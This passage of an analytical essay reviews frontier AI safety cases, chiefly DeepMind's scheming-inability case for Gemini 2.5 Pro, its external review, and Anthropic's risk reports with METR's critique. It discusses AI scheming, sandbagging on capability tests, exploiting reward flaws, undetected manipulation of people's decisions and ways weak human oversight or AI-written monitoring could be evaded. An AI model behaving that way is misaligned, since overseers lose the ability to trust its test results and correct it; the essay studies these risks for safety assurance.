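- **Product, for independent claims:** *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*
- **Sum of doubts, a lower limit in every case:** 1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂) + … + (1 − *pₙ*)]

The two results are close when confidence in each claim is high, but they diverge quickly as confidence falls. With five claims at 80% confidence each, the product is 33% and the lower limit is zero.

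The product can never be higher than the probability of the weakest claim. If confidence in the puzzles is 70%, the product falls to 57%, and even certainty about the other four claims would raise it only to 70%. A developer in that position would gain little from another review of the test scores.

These figures estimate how likely the argument's claims are to be true. A 77% chance that all five are true doesn't mean a 23% chance of disaster, because a model can be harmless even if the argument for its safety is wrong.

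### Putting numbers on the template

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried this on a small part of the cyber template's branch about novel attacks. They first had to expand that part because the template gives so little detail there. They didn't calculate confidence in the inability argument as a whole.

Barrett and colleagues' expanded claim is that the developer will detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. It depends on three other claims: monitoring detects every novel attack within one day, the developer updates the safety case within five more days, and the model goes offline within one day after that. For illustration, they assumed that, given the evidence, these three claims had probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. They also assigned probabilities to four supporting assumptions. Multiplying all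 seven probabilities gave about 20%. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero.

They then calculated that 95% confidence in the seven-day claim would require about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components, whichever method they used. They expected this to be extremely difficult to achieve, especially for a prediction such as whether executives would switch off a profitable model. The whole safety case has many more components, and 95% might not be enough for a catastrophic risk.

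The paper wrongly states that summing the doubts assumes independence. The sum is an upper limit on the overall doubt for any set of claims that must all be true, whether or not they are independent. The mistake doesn't affect the 99.3% figure.

Someone also has to supply the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. They used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the experts, assigning them roles such as economist or policy analyst. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's human forecasters, meaning they more closely matched how often the events happened.

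The panel then estimated how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to be valid. It put seven between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, that a scheming model could get round the extra training, at 19%. The team repeated the process and counts it as a strength that the estimates varied little. This makes the method reproducible, but 50 copies of one model share blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The forecasting test doesn't help much either, because a Metaculus question has a definite answer by a certain date, unlike the question of whether evaluators might choose convenient tasks under pressure.

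If these estimates are taken literally and the defeaters are independent, the template would have less than a 1-in-3,000 chance of having no valid defeater. Barrett and colleagues expect a developer to deal with most of the defeaters before finishing a real case, so the figure mainly reflects how much work the template leaves to them.

Barrett and colleagues' more useful finding concerns the monitoring. The *Assurance 2.0* method requires a team that accepts some remaining doubt to assess the risk it carries. But the developer is relying on monitoring because nobody can foresee a novel attack, so nobody can estimate how much harm a late response would allow. The researchers suggest putting more effort into resilience, the ability to withstand attacks that nobody predicted.

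Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed *Assurance 2.0*, are cautious about such numbers. They want reviewers to establish that an argument is logically sound before anyone calculates a probability for it, because a calculation can't correct a bad inference. Barrett and colleagues report that Bloomfield and Rushby see probabilities as mainly useful for less critical systems, where a team may reasonably accept lower confidence to save effort. They advise caution with absolute values because the inputs are subjective and the methods are pessimistic. They recommend that a developer who wants to claim that the chance of a disaster is below some limit put that limit in the goal and argue for it directly.

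The pessimism means that a thorough safety case can score worse than a careless one. Splitting a vague claim into several precise ones usually makes an argument easier to check, but every added claim with any doubt lowers the total score. Bloomfield and Rushby let reviewers adjust for this by hand, which makes the result more sensible but less objective.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2026) proposes a newer method that treats claims differently according to how independent and diverse they are. Diversity matters when either of two arguments would be enough on its own. If the two are independent and each has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that both are wrong is only 1%. A developer might hope to combine puzzles and an uplift study in this way, but it would have to show that they don't share a weakness, and both take place in a laboratory with no real attackers.

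### The York critique

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York raise a more basic objection. They argue that writers on frontier AI have borrowed the name of the safety case but left out much of the method. Safety cases were supposedly worth borrowing because safety-critical industries had used them for decades, but that reason no longer holds if the important parts are missing.

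The main omission is the system's history. In other fields, engineers begin a safety case when development starts and maintain it until the system goes out of use. Frontier safety cases are mostly about whether a finished model is safe to release, and they rely on testing it. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". A safety case begun after the important decisions have been made can do little except confirm them, which was one of the dangers Haddon-Cave saw in the Nimrod's paperwork.

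Feakins and colleagues also find too little systematic work on hazards. Many frontier cases cover only catastrophes, which some papers define as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. If a model has learned the wrong goal, they ask, does that fault become a hazard only once it could cause damage on that scale, and who decides? A conventional risk assessment would record the fault first and then judge its likelihood and severity.

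Barrett and colleagues object that the cyber template's claim about novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. Users of CAE may leave out the argument where the reasoning is obvious, but here it isn't. If Goemans and colleagues had written one, they would probably have noticed that monitoring doesn't support a claim of "no risk". Barrett and colleagues replace that claim with a narrower seven-day claim, which evidence could at least bear on.

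Feakins and colleagues rework ideas from existing sketches into a case in GSN to show what they want instead. Its goal is that a frontier system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". The two hazardous events it covers are deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and a model with capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and after deployment, with evidence for every stage.

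Their weapons example begins with training data, which contains some dangerous knowledge that developers can't completely remove. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback to discourage harmful answers. Because that training is imperfect, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it responds. Whoever is responsible then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

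This makes the developer's decisions much easier to follow than a single test score does. However, the case cites general research instead of results for a particular model, so it shows that controls exist but not that they work well enough. In the weapons example, the risk that the responsible person accepts is a side effect of human feedback, which makes the model more inclined to flatter its users. The example doesn't estimate how many dangerous answers would still get through, which is the residual risk a reviewer would most want to know.

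Developers could rightly reply that a model's training history doesn't affect whether an inability claim is true, but it does affect how much to trust the tests behind the claim. For example, a reviewer who knows that training rewarded a model for pleasing its graders has more reason to worry that its test answers are unrepresentative.

They could also call the comparison with aircraft unfair. Engineers specify what a wing must do before they build it, whereas a language model's abilities emerge from training. Feakins and colleagues partly accept this. They expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly for frontier AI, and they doubt that mathematical proofs of correctness can work for such complex systems. They also acknowledge that the tests in the frontier literature are rigorous and that developers' system cards already serve some of the functions of a hazard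 log.

In their defence, Goemans and colleagues limited the template to deployment, noted that earlier decisions matter too, and included monitoring and revision after release.

The York critique has become more relevant as models have become more capable. A developer arguing that a model lacks dangerous skills could plausibly test the finished model and stop there. But a case that relies on safeguards needs the kind of continuous record that Feakins and colleagues ask for, because people design, test, maintain and sometimes break safeguards.

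### Starting from the whole system

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) had already proposed a way to fit model tests into a conventional safety case. Their argument starts with the people an AI system affects and works down to the model. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded.

The case starts with an ethical argument that the system distributes its benefits and risks fairly, including that no group bears only risks. The next level is a safety argument for the whole system in its setting, such as a ferry with its crew and route. The argument about the AI model sits below that. For a model built for one purpose, it is based on AMLAS, the method behind the SMIRK case. A general-purpose model has a different module, in which the developer argues for each dangerous capability either that it can't lead to an unacceptable outcome or that controls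 reduce the risk. The cyber template would fit into this module.

One of their examples shows what developers can gain by starting from the system. Researchers had trained an AI system to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors know that suddenly changing the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can seriously harm a patient. The system recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The researchers altered the training to penalise such changes, and the figure fell to 8%. They knew from the hospital setting that this behaviour was dangerous, which a general accuracy score might not have revealed.

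General-purpose models are harder to fit in, because their developers don't know where people will use them. Habli and colleagues argue that a model can't cause harm by itself, because somebody with hostile intentions and enough resources still has to act on any dangerous knowledge it supplies. That argument is less convincing for cyberattacks now that a model working as an agent can carry out many of the steps. Habli and colleagues do accept that some capabilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, are worrying in any setting, and that developers should rule them out before anyone decides how to use the model.

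Both starting points are necessary. The pharmacy chain from the earlier example could make an excellent case that its chatbot gives the right doses and its filter works, while hackers use the same underlying model through another service. The pharmacy cannot assess that risk, so the model's developer has to. Testing the model's cyber skills, however, would not reveal whether the pharmacy's chatbot confuses pounds with kilograms.

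The BIG paper explains how the parts connect but doesn't work through a complete case for a system built on a general-purpose model. Its example for that module is a government test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which users could get round the safeguards. Habli and colleagues call for more case studies of real systems.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates that teams can combine, which are meant to make such cases quicker to write. It is by Lee, Zhu and colleagues, most of them at Australia's national science agency. Like the BIG argument, the templates usually start from a system in a stated setting. A typical goal is that a system is acceptably safe "for document summarisation within approved enterprise environments". But teams can also use the templates to make claims about a model's own limits, so they could include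 an inability argument as one part of a case.

In each template, the team states the baseline or threshold it uses, the quality its evidence must have, and the events that require a new check. The pharmacy would know from the last item when to test its chatbot again.

Some of the worked examples fall short of these standards. In one, a new language model is judged safe because it does at least as well as widely used models on safety benchmarks, but nobody has established that those models are safe. Lee and colleagues found the same fault in the studies they reviewed.

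The templates also leave the meaning of inability unclear, because they treat refusals differently. Lee and colleagues classify a refusal as a control if a separate filter produces it, but as an intrinsic limit if it comes from the model's training. In their example of an intrinsic argument, the claim is that a system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", and the support is training that makes the model refuse. Goemans and colleagues would not count refusals as inability, because their claim has to hold without safeguards. Their definition is safer, because a model that refuses still has the knowledge.

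## Google DeepMind's case on scheming and its outside review

One of the defeaters in the cyber template was that a model might hide its abilities. In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about a related danger, scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. They argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro isn't capable enough to cause severe harm this way. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model family, describes it as the company's most capable model at the time.

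Six outsiders reviewed the case and published their findings in April 2026 as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They praised the case for its clarity but concluded that it didn't justify its main claim.

### Two abilities, at least one of them missing

DeepMind first argues that a misaligned model, meaning one whose goals conflict with its developers' intentions, would need both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. It would need enough stealth to evade oversight as well as the most skilled humans could, and at least basic situational awareness, which means knowing facts about itself and its surroundings and being able to use them. DeepMind then argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, and supports this claim with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

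With *H* for severe harm, *S* for stealth and *A* for awareness, the argument is:

- If the model could cause *H*, it has both *S* and *A*.
- The model does not have both *S* and *A*.
- Therefore the model could not cause *H*.

The argument is deductive, as Rushby wanted the upper levels of every assurance case to be, so reviewers can concentrate on the premises.

The argument also doesn't require showing that the model's goals are good, which would be much harder. If it is sound, it holds even for a model with bad goals, because the model couldn't act on them without someone noticing.

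DeepMind set the threshold for stealth by comparing the model with employees. It argues that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as those people to succeed. The first branch therefore depends on the claim that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm."

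The second branch is easier to support because the model only has to lack one of the two abilities. Suppose DeepMind were 80% sure that the model lacks stealth and 80% sure that it lacks awareness. If those judgements were independent, it could be 96% sure that at least one ability is missing, but only 64% sure that both are.

The reviewers recommended the stricter version, in which the developer shows that the model lacks both stealth and awareness of its surroundings, because they thought either ability alone could be enough. A stealthy model without that awareness might find the information it needs in its instructions, and an aware model without stealth might persuade staff to reduce their oversight. The 96% figure is also too high, because a model that was deliberately doing badly would probably fail both groups of tests.

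### One day a week for three months

Each reviewer spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or about four person-months in total. Together they had experience in safety engineering, machine learning and AI governance, though for some it was their first safety case. Phuong clarified the main claim before they started, and DeepMind could comment on a draft. Otherwise the reviewers worked from published documents. They had much less contact with the developer than METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has had in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

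The reviewers used *Assurance 2.0*, which requires that no credible doubt remain that could change the conclusion. Bloomfield, one of the method's two developers, is also an author of the paper, so the review demonstrates the method but does not test it independently. To counter confirmation bias, the reviewers followed Leveson's advice and set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

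The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they wouldn't influence one another. They then checked its scope, including which decision it was meant to support, which harms it covered and for how long, and worked out which system the claim was about. Two of them went through the argument element by element, taking one branch each, and then criticised each other's lists of defeaters.

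The reviewers next tested the theory behind the argument. In *Assurance 2.0*, a theory is a self-contained account of an assurance method, with its own argument for why the method works, so that many cases can reuse it. DeepMind cited no such theory, so the reviewers identified the most important one it had relied on implicitly, that severe harm needs both stealth and awareness, and looked for counter-examples. Finally, they weighed the test results and wrote counter-cases.

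The reviewers published a list of 20 defeaters, half of which DeepMind had already noted. For example, DeepMind had pointed out that an AI agent might act too fast for people to oversee. DeepMind called its defeaters important but still expected the case to hold in the near future. It did not estimate the risks or explain why they were acceptable, both of which *Assurance 2.0* requires, so the reviewers judged the case incomplete. The ten defeaters that DeepMind had not noted would have been enough for the same verdict.

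At least the most experienced reviewers could see many of the problems on the first reading. The reviewers write that with closer contact, they could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing documents. Instead, they spent part of the three months writing substitutes.

### What the case left undefined

DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the case. In another 2025 paper, it described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The crash of one self-driving car would be too small to count and the permanent destruction of humanity clearly would count, which leaves a very wide range in between. The reviewers replied that the developer has to state a threshold until society agrees on one. To continue their work, they defined severe harm as a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more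 than 100 people or causes thousands of casualties.

The main claim was also broader than the argument for it. In its diagram, DeepMind claims that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The text is mostly about severe harm through scheming, which leaves out harm from a model that makes a mistake or openly follows a bad instruction. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording on purpose because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not a model was scheming. In that case, the developer needs evidence about the oversight as well as the model.

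DeepMind also words the claim more strongly in the diagram than in the abstract. It describes the models as "almost certainly incapable" in the abstract, but uses "could not" in the diagram. The diagram's claim therefore lacks what Toulmin called a qualifier, here "almost certainly", which most assurance cases also omit.

It is unclear which system the claim is about. DeepMind wrote that the case applies to "internal deployment", which could mean use by its own researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Search, Android and Chrome. The term could also refer to the language model alone or to the model with tools, memory and software that lets it work through long tasks. The reviewers wrote their own description of a realistic internal system, with eleven components, and concluded that DeepMind's tests had covered only one, the language model.

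The other ten components matter because they can supply what the model lacks. For example, a model that knows nothing about its surroundings could learn from a document an engineer gives it which of its actions people monitor. Memory that lasts between sessions could let it collect such facts over weeks, whereas most of DeepMind's awareness tests lasted a single session.

Several records that normally accompany a safety case were missing or unpublished. DeepMind described three ways a scheming model might cause harm, by sabotaging code, research or decisions, but published no hazard log with causes, consequences and severity ratings. It set no target for how low the risk should be. It described its tests in detail but didn't link them to safety requirements.

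The SMIRK case was much better in this respect, because a reader could trace the hazard of a missed pedestrian to a limit and then to a measured rate. DeepMind's case has no requirement from which the pass marks could be derived. DeepMind described thresholds in its tests as "somewhat arbitrary".

### From the model card to the release

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) dates from 9 May, but the reviewers examined a version from June, which cites the scheming case. In it, Google reports that the experimental version of the model from March had not reached an alert threshold for a critical capability level, the company's term for an ability that could make a model dangerous without further mitigations.

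Google had made the model available on 25 March. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that it still had no model card. A spokesperson told the magazine that the company had tested the model before release and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments with this release (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’ over delayed Gemini*).

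DeepMind published the scheming case after releasing the model. It might have done the tests and the reasoning earlier, but the reviewers couldn't establish whether anyone had used the case in the release decision. The September 2025 version of Google's safety framework made the case look more like research, because it called the approach to misalignment exploratory and the thresholds illustrative.

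The case also doesn't match the card's setting, because the case is about internal use, while the card accompanies a model that the public can use. DeepMind suggested that its analysis could extend to other settings but didn't examine how they differ. A reader who follows the card's reference finds a claim about "AI model X in deployment Y", with placeholders instead of a version and a setting. In the pharmacy example, the equivalent would be a model card entry that links to a test of an unspecified chatbot in the staff room.

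### Severe harm without stealth

The reviewers challenged the theory most directly by looking for cases where people had caused severe harm under ordinary oversight without unusual stealth, and they found two clear examples.

On 19 July 2024, a faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. The reviewers put the losses in the UK alone at $2 billion or more, but the estimate they cite is for losses of up to £2.3 billion. Worldwide damage was still very probably above their $1 billion threshold.

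On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million. The case shows how quickly one bad change can do damage, but it was not severe harm by the reviewers' definition, because the loss was less than half their threshold and they report no deaths.

The CrowdStrike incident is a rebutting defeater for DeepMind's claim that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, and DeepMind could reply that its argument is about deliberate sabotage. But if an honest mistake can pass a company's checks, sabotage that looks the same could pass them too. The saboteur would need permission to make the change and a plausible excuse, but perhaps not much stealth, because the damage would be done before anyone investigated.

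A better reply is that such accidents are extremely rare compared with the number of updates companies release. A person who submits a few changes a week therefore has little chance of getting a disastrous one through, but the low accident rate would be less reassuring for a model that submits thousands.

The evidence DeepMind cited for its theory was also weak. It listed "threat modelling and examples" as support for the claim about people, but *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that DeepMind's paper contains no formal threat model or worked example for that claim. The nearest thing is a short paragraph on the record of human oversight.

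DeepMind cited two sources as evidence of expert consensus that a model needs situational awareness. One of them also describes failures that need no awareness, such as a model learning to exploit flaws in how its trainers reward it. The reviewers concluded that the sources support only the weaker claim that awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, not that severe harm begins at a "basic" level of awareness. Citing sound evidence for a claim it doesn't support is a common fault in assurance cases.

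### Weighing the test results

Two of the reviewers weighed the test results by comparing how probable each result would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, written P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*) for evidence *E* and claim *C*. A ratio of 10 is strong support for the claim, a ratio of 1 is no support, and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

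The same test result can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. Suppose a model has failed the stealth tests. The narrow claim is that the model can't reliably do well on these particular tests. As an invented example, say the model would fail 95% of the time if this claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.2, or about 4.8, so someone who started out 50% confident in the claim should now be about 83% confident.

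The safety-relevant claim is that the model lacks the stealth it would need to do harm in real use. If this is true, the model would again fail the tests 95% of the time. But if it is false, the model might still fail them 60% of the time, because its stealth might depend on tools it didn't have in the tests. The ratio of these two probabilities is only about 1.6, so a failed test raises confidence in the claim from 50% to 61%.

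The reviewers didn't publish any such numbers, because they thought the probabilities too subjective and the tests too similar to one another. They used five categories instead, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. Their judgements were:

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests are good stand-ins for the ability | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |
| The model did badly on the tests | Moderate confirmation | Moderate confirmation |
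| The model lacks the ability that matters in deployment | Weak confirmation | Weak confirmation |

The model may well have lacked both abilities, but "weak confirmation" means that the test results should raise a reader's confidence in this only slightly.

There is less evidence than the number of tests suggests. Nine of the eleven awareness tests measured essentially the same ability, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. The reviewers thought that two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. They treated two others inconsistently, as nearly neutral in one part of the paper and as weak evidence against the claim in another.

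Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is a particular problem for tests of the ability to scheme, because a scheming model would have a reason to fail them. This problem did not arise with SMIRK's detector, which would not miss pedestrians on purpose. If every model with the ability to scheme hid it perfectly, models with and without it would fail the tests equally often. The likelihood ratio would be 1, so no number of tests would provide evidence about whether a model had the ability.

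That is an extreme case, because a model would have to recognise the tests and know which result its developers hoped for. The reviewers present no evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro did this. They object that DeepMind acknowledged the possibility but took no measures against it. They also ask for proof that no sandbagging occurred, which is probably more than any developer could supply. The extra training that Goemans and colleagues suggested as a safeguard would be a more realistic request.

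The two reviewers who did the weighing found that it forced them to look at the evidence from different angles, but they said its outputs weren't directly useful. They recommend doing it only if time permits.

### Three counter-cases

A counter-case is a structured argument against a safety case. It connects several doubts, whereas a list of defeaters leaves the reader to work out how they add up. In each of their three counter-cases, the reviewers argue that DeepMind hadn't justified its conclusion, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm.

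Besides raising concerns about sandbagging and the narrow range of tests, the reviewers object that the situational awareness tests recorded only what the model did. A model that understood its situation but chose not to act on it would have scored the same as one that did not understand it. The tests will also stop working once a model is stealthy enough to beat them, and DeepMind had no way to tell when that had happened.

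The reviewers add that systems capable of severe harm usually need a failure probability of around one in a billion, which nobody can demonstrate by testing alone. By the rule of three, demonstrating it would take about three billion independent trials without a failure. The comparison is loose, because that figure describes how often a system fails in operation, while DeepMind's claim is about what a model can do at all. But established industries combine tests with other evidence, such as design analysis and operating records, and DeepMind relied almost entirely on tests.

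The second counter-case is about human oversight. DeepMind didn't specify who would check the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or who could shut the model down. The comparison with employees is doubtful. AI agents work faster than people and can produce more than anyone could review. Many copies of one model may also share the same fault. Companies have a financial incentive to check the agents' work less, and reviewers get tired and come to trust a system that is usually right. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.

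If AI systems help to write the monitoring software, oversight depends partly on the models it is meant to oversee. One model could introduce a flaw that hides the next model's behaviour.

The third counter-case is that DeepMind gave evidence only about the product. A company also needs to control changes between versions, protect its testing software from tampering, give somebody the authority to stop a release, and make sure the people doing the safety work are competent. Without control over changes, results for one version don't carry over to an updated one. This resembles the York researchers' complaint that frontier safety cases test finished models and ignore the rest of the system's history. The demand is fair for a company deciding whether to deploy a model, but hardly any research paper could meet it.

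The counter-case on oversight is probably the most damaging. Setting the bar at top human-level stealth makes sense only if people watch the model at least as closely as they watch employees. If oversight is weaker, a less stealthy model could evade it, so the same test scores would no longer be low enough to rule that out. Better tests of the model couldn't fix this, because the missing evidence is about the people and procedures overseeing it.

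DeepMind's case may not really be an inability argument, a doubt that some of the reviewers noted at the start but didn't develop. Goemans and colleagues require an inability claim to hold without safeguards, and human oversight is a safeguard. By that definition, DeepMind's argument is partly a control argument, so it needs evidence that the controls work.

### A research paper judged as a release decision

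The reviewers judged the case by the standard for one that supports a deployment decision. If DeepMind meant it as a research exercise, many of their objections are about things it was not meant to provide. That reading fits the placeholders for the model and the deployment, which suggest a template, and the fact that named researchers signed the case. The reviewers recommend that the company itself be the author of any case behind a release, because it is responsible for the decision.

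The reviewers also found DeepMind's case unusually explicit about its structure, its reliance on tests and some of its own defeaters, compared with most public justifications for deploying a frontier model. DeepMind had released the tests for others to use. The reviewers describe the gaps as typical of the field and worry that criticism could discourage other developers from publishing their cases. Publishing only test scores gives outsiders much less to criticise without making a company's argument any stronger.

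Even so, it is hard to treat the case purely as research when the model card cites it. Users and buyers will read a reference to a safety case as a reason to think the model is safe. DeepMind could have prevented much of the confusion by adding a sentence to the card saying what role the case had played.

### Four months later

DeepMind limited the case to Gemini 2.5 Pro and its "immediate successors" within four months. A time limit is sensible, but the reviewers point out that DeepMind didn't tie this one to anything measurable, such as a score on the awareness tests at which the case would no longer apply.

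The case depends on the model being unable to scheme, but developers are also working to improve the abilities that scheming requires. Situational awareness makes an agent more useful, and stealth draws on planning and creativity, which customers want. Deception requires a model to understand what other people believe, which also makes it a better conversation partner. Ordinary product development will therefore tend to make an inability argument about scheming invalid, even if no one tries to build a deceptive model.

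External review is slow compared with a four-month limit. The review alone took three months and came out almost a year after the case, which had long since lapsed. Its findings could help with the next case but came too late to affect any decision this one could have supported.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers a much newer model. Its chapter on loss of control, the category that includes scheming, assesses the model against capability thresholds and then adds a "holistic assessment" of the risk. This has separate sections on its scope and key assumptions, both of which the reviewers had asked developers to state. The chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons includes a section on deliberate underperformance in tests. The report also covers monitoring and prevention in a section on AI control, so the company no longer presents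 scheming only in terms of what the model is unable to do.

Google also included an alignment assessment, which partly covers cheating, overreach and specification gaming (meeting the letter of a task but not its purpose). Behavioural tests could remain useful after an inability argument no longer holds, but sandbagging would still be a problem because a scheming model that recognised a test would behave well.

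## Anthropic's case on automated AI research and METR's reviews

DeepMind drew its argument about scheming as a diagram, so its reviewers could go through it element by element. Anthropic argues for the safety of its Claude models in long prose documents called risk reports. A risk report covers one threat at a time, makes claims about what the models can do and how the company limits the danger, gives evidence, and ends with a verdict on the overall risk. It is a safety case, though it isn't laid out like one. Because it is written in prose, readers have to find the argument for themselves, a problem engineers complained about in 1995.

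Anthropic tried out the form in 2025 with a pilot report on the models it had deployed by that summer. The pilot was practice for duties the company might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules. Anthropic concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the models contributing substantially to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. It released the report with two reviews, one internal and one by METR, the nonprofit evaluator.

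Full reports followed in February and August 2026. The August report came out on the 14th and covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had been sceptical of these reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he now values them because they reveal mistakes that the company didn't have to disclose.

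### What "low" commits the author to

Anthropic rates risks in words such as "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) compares the August ratings with February's for the four threats the reports cover. The risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". One of the ratings for chemical and biological weapons also got worse, after Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filters. The risk from automated research stayed at "low", though Anthropic was less confident in that rating. No threat was rated above "low".

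Words like these show whether a risk is rising or falling, but not how large it is. If "low" meant a chance of one in 20 for each of the four threats, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as high as 20%. If it meant one in 1,000, the total would be at most 0.4%. "Low" could describe either level, though most people would accept a product only at the lower one.

The same problem arises when an author rates a single claim in an argument as "unlikely" or "somewhat likely". One reader might take "somewhat likely" to mean 30% and another 70%, and almost no later event could show that the author was wrong.

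Goemans and colleagues gave a reasonable argument for avoiding numbers in the cyber template, which is that nobody can reliably convert test scores into a probability of harm. An invented figure would only look more precise than words. But an author who uses words can still say what evidence would change the grade. Anthropic partly did this in February, when it wrote that its reports would have to become more comprehensive if it grew less confident that its model couldn't automate research. However, this condition depends on Anthropic's own confidence, which outsiders can't observe.

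### The February argument

In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6, then its latest model, and for any less capable Anthropic model. The worry is that an AI system able to do research by itself could lead to dangerous technologies, including more capable AI systems, faster than people could prepare for them.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reconstructs the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

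1. Opus 4.6 can't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. It is therefore not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating AI research.
3. AI research is an early proxy for other fields, so the model isn't close to automating those either.
4. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field is therefore very low.

This is an inability argument, like the one in the cyber template. Anthropic chose AI research as the proxy because it understands that field best. If a model began to automate research anywhere, Anthropic would expect to notice it there early.

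For the first step, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The evidence would normally be tests that the model failed, but models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, scoring too close to the maximum for the tests to show the limits of their abilities.

The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is a level on Anthropic's scale of AI safety levels, where higher levels require stricter safeguards. Respondents read at the start that the survey was one of the company's main inputs in deciding whether to rule out ASL-4. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an "L4", an entry-level researcher, within three months. Respondents were to assume modest improvements in tools and scaffolding, the software that lets a model work through long tasks. The lowest answer they could give was "Unlikely within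 3 mo (<50% chance)."

Eleven people chose that answer. Anthropic contacted the other five by direct message and reported that they either had been thinking of "an easier or different threshold" or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

### METR's objections to the survey

METR published its review on 8 May 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and directed most of its criticism at the survey.

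The survey's answer options were too coarse. Respondents who put the chance at 1% or at 45% would have ticked the same box, so the answers, as METR points out, leave a range from 0% to 50%. In the terms DeepMind's reviewers used, the survey has a likelihood ratio of about 1 between a negligible chance and a worrying one. Anthropic could fairly reply that replacing a junior researcher isn't a catastrophe, so a 45% chance that the model could do so implies a much smaller chance of catastrophe. But the report argued only about what the model could do, and made no separate claim about how likely harm would be if the model had that ability.

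METR also doubted that the staff could judge the matter well. After running randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity, it was sceptical that people's answers about AI's effect on their own work are well calibrated. It especially doubted guesses about the most anyone could get out of a model the respondent had barely used.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also supports this doubt. It discusses a reported fourfold productivity gain among Anthropic's staff from a later model. Taken literally, the figure means that AI help is worth as much to the company as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour they work now, which the post argues is very unlikely. If staff tend to overrate AI, the February survey would have erred on the side of caution, but nobody has shown that they also overrate it when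 asked whether a model could replace a colleague.

METR thought it plausible that the wording led people to understate what the model could do, although it rated the problem as minor. Besides the title and the opening statement, the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

METR gave the same rating to the follow-up messages. People might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But even a neutral follow-up would have skewed the result, because Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk. Nobody would have found out if two of the eleven others had misread the question in the opposite direction.

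The sample of 16 was another minor issue. METR asked for a larger one next time, with details of what access each respondent had to the model and for how long. It also asked for neutral wording, and for either a "<1% chance" option or a way for respondents to enter any percentage.

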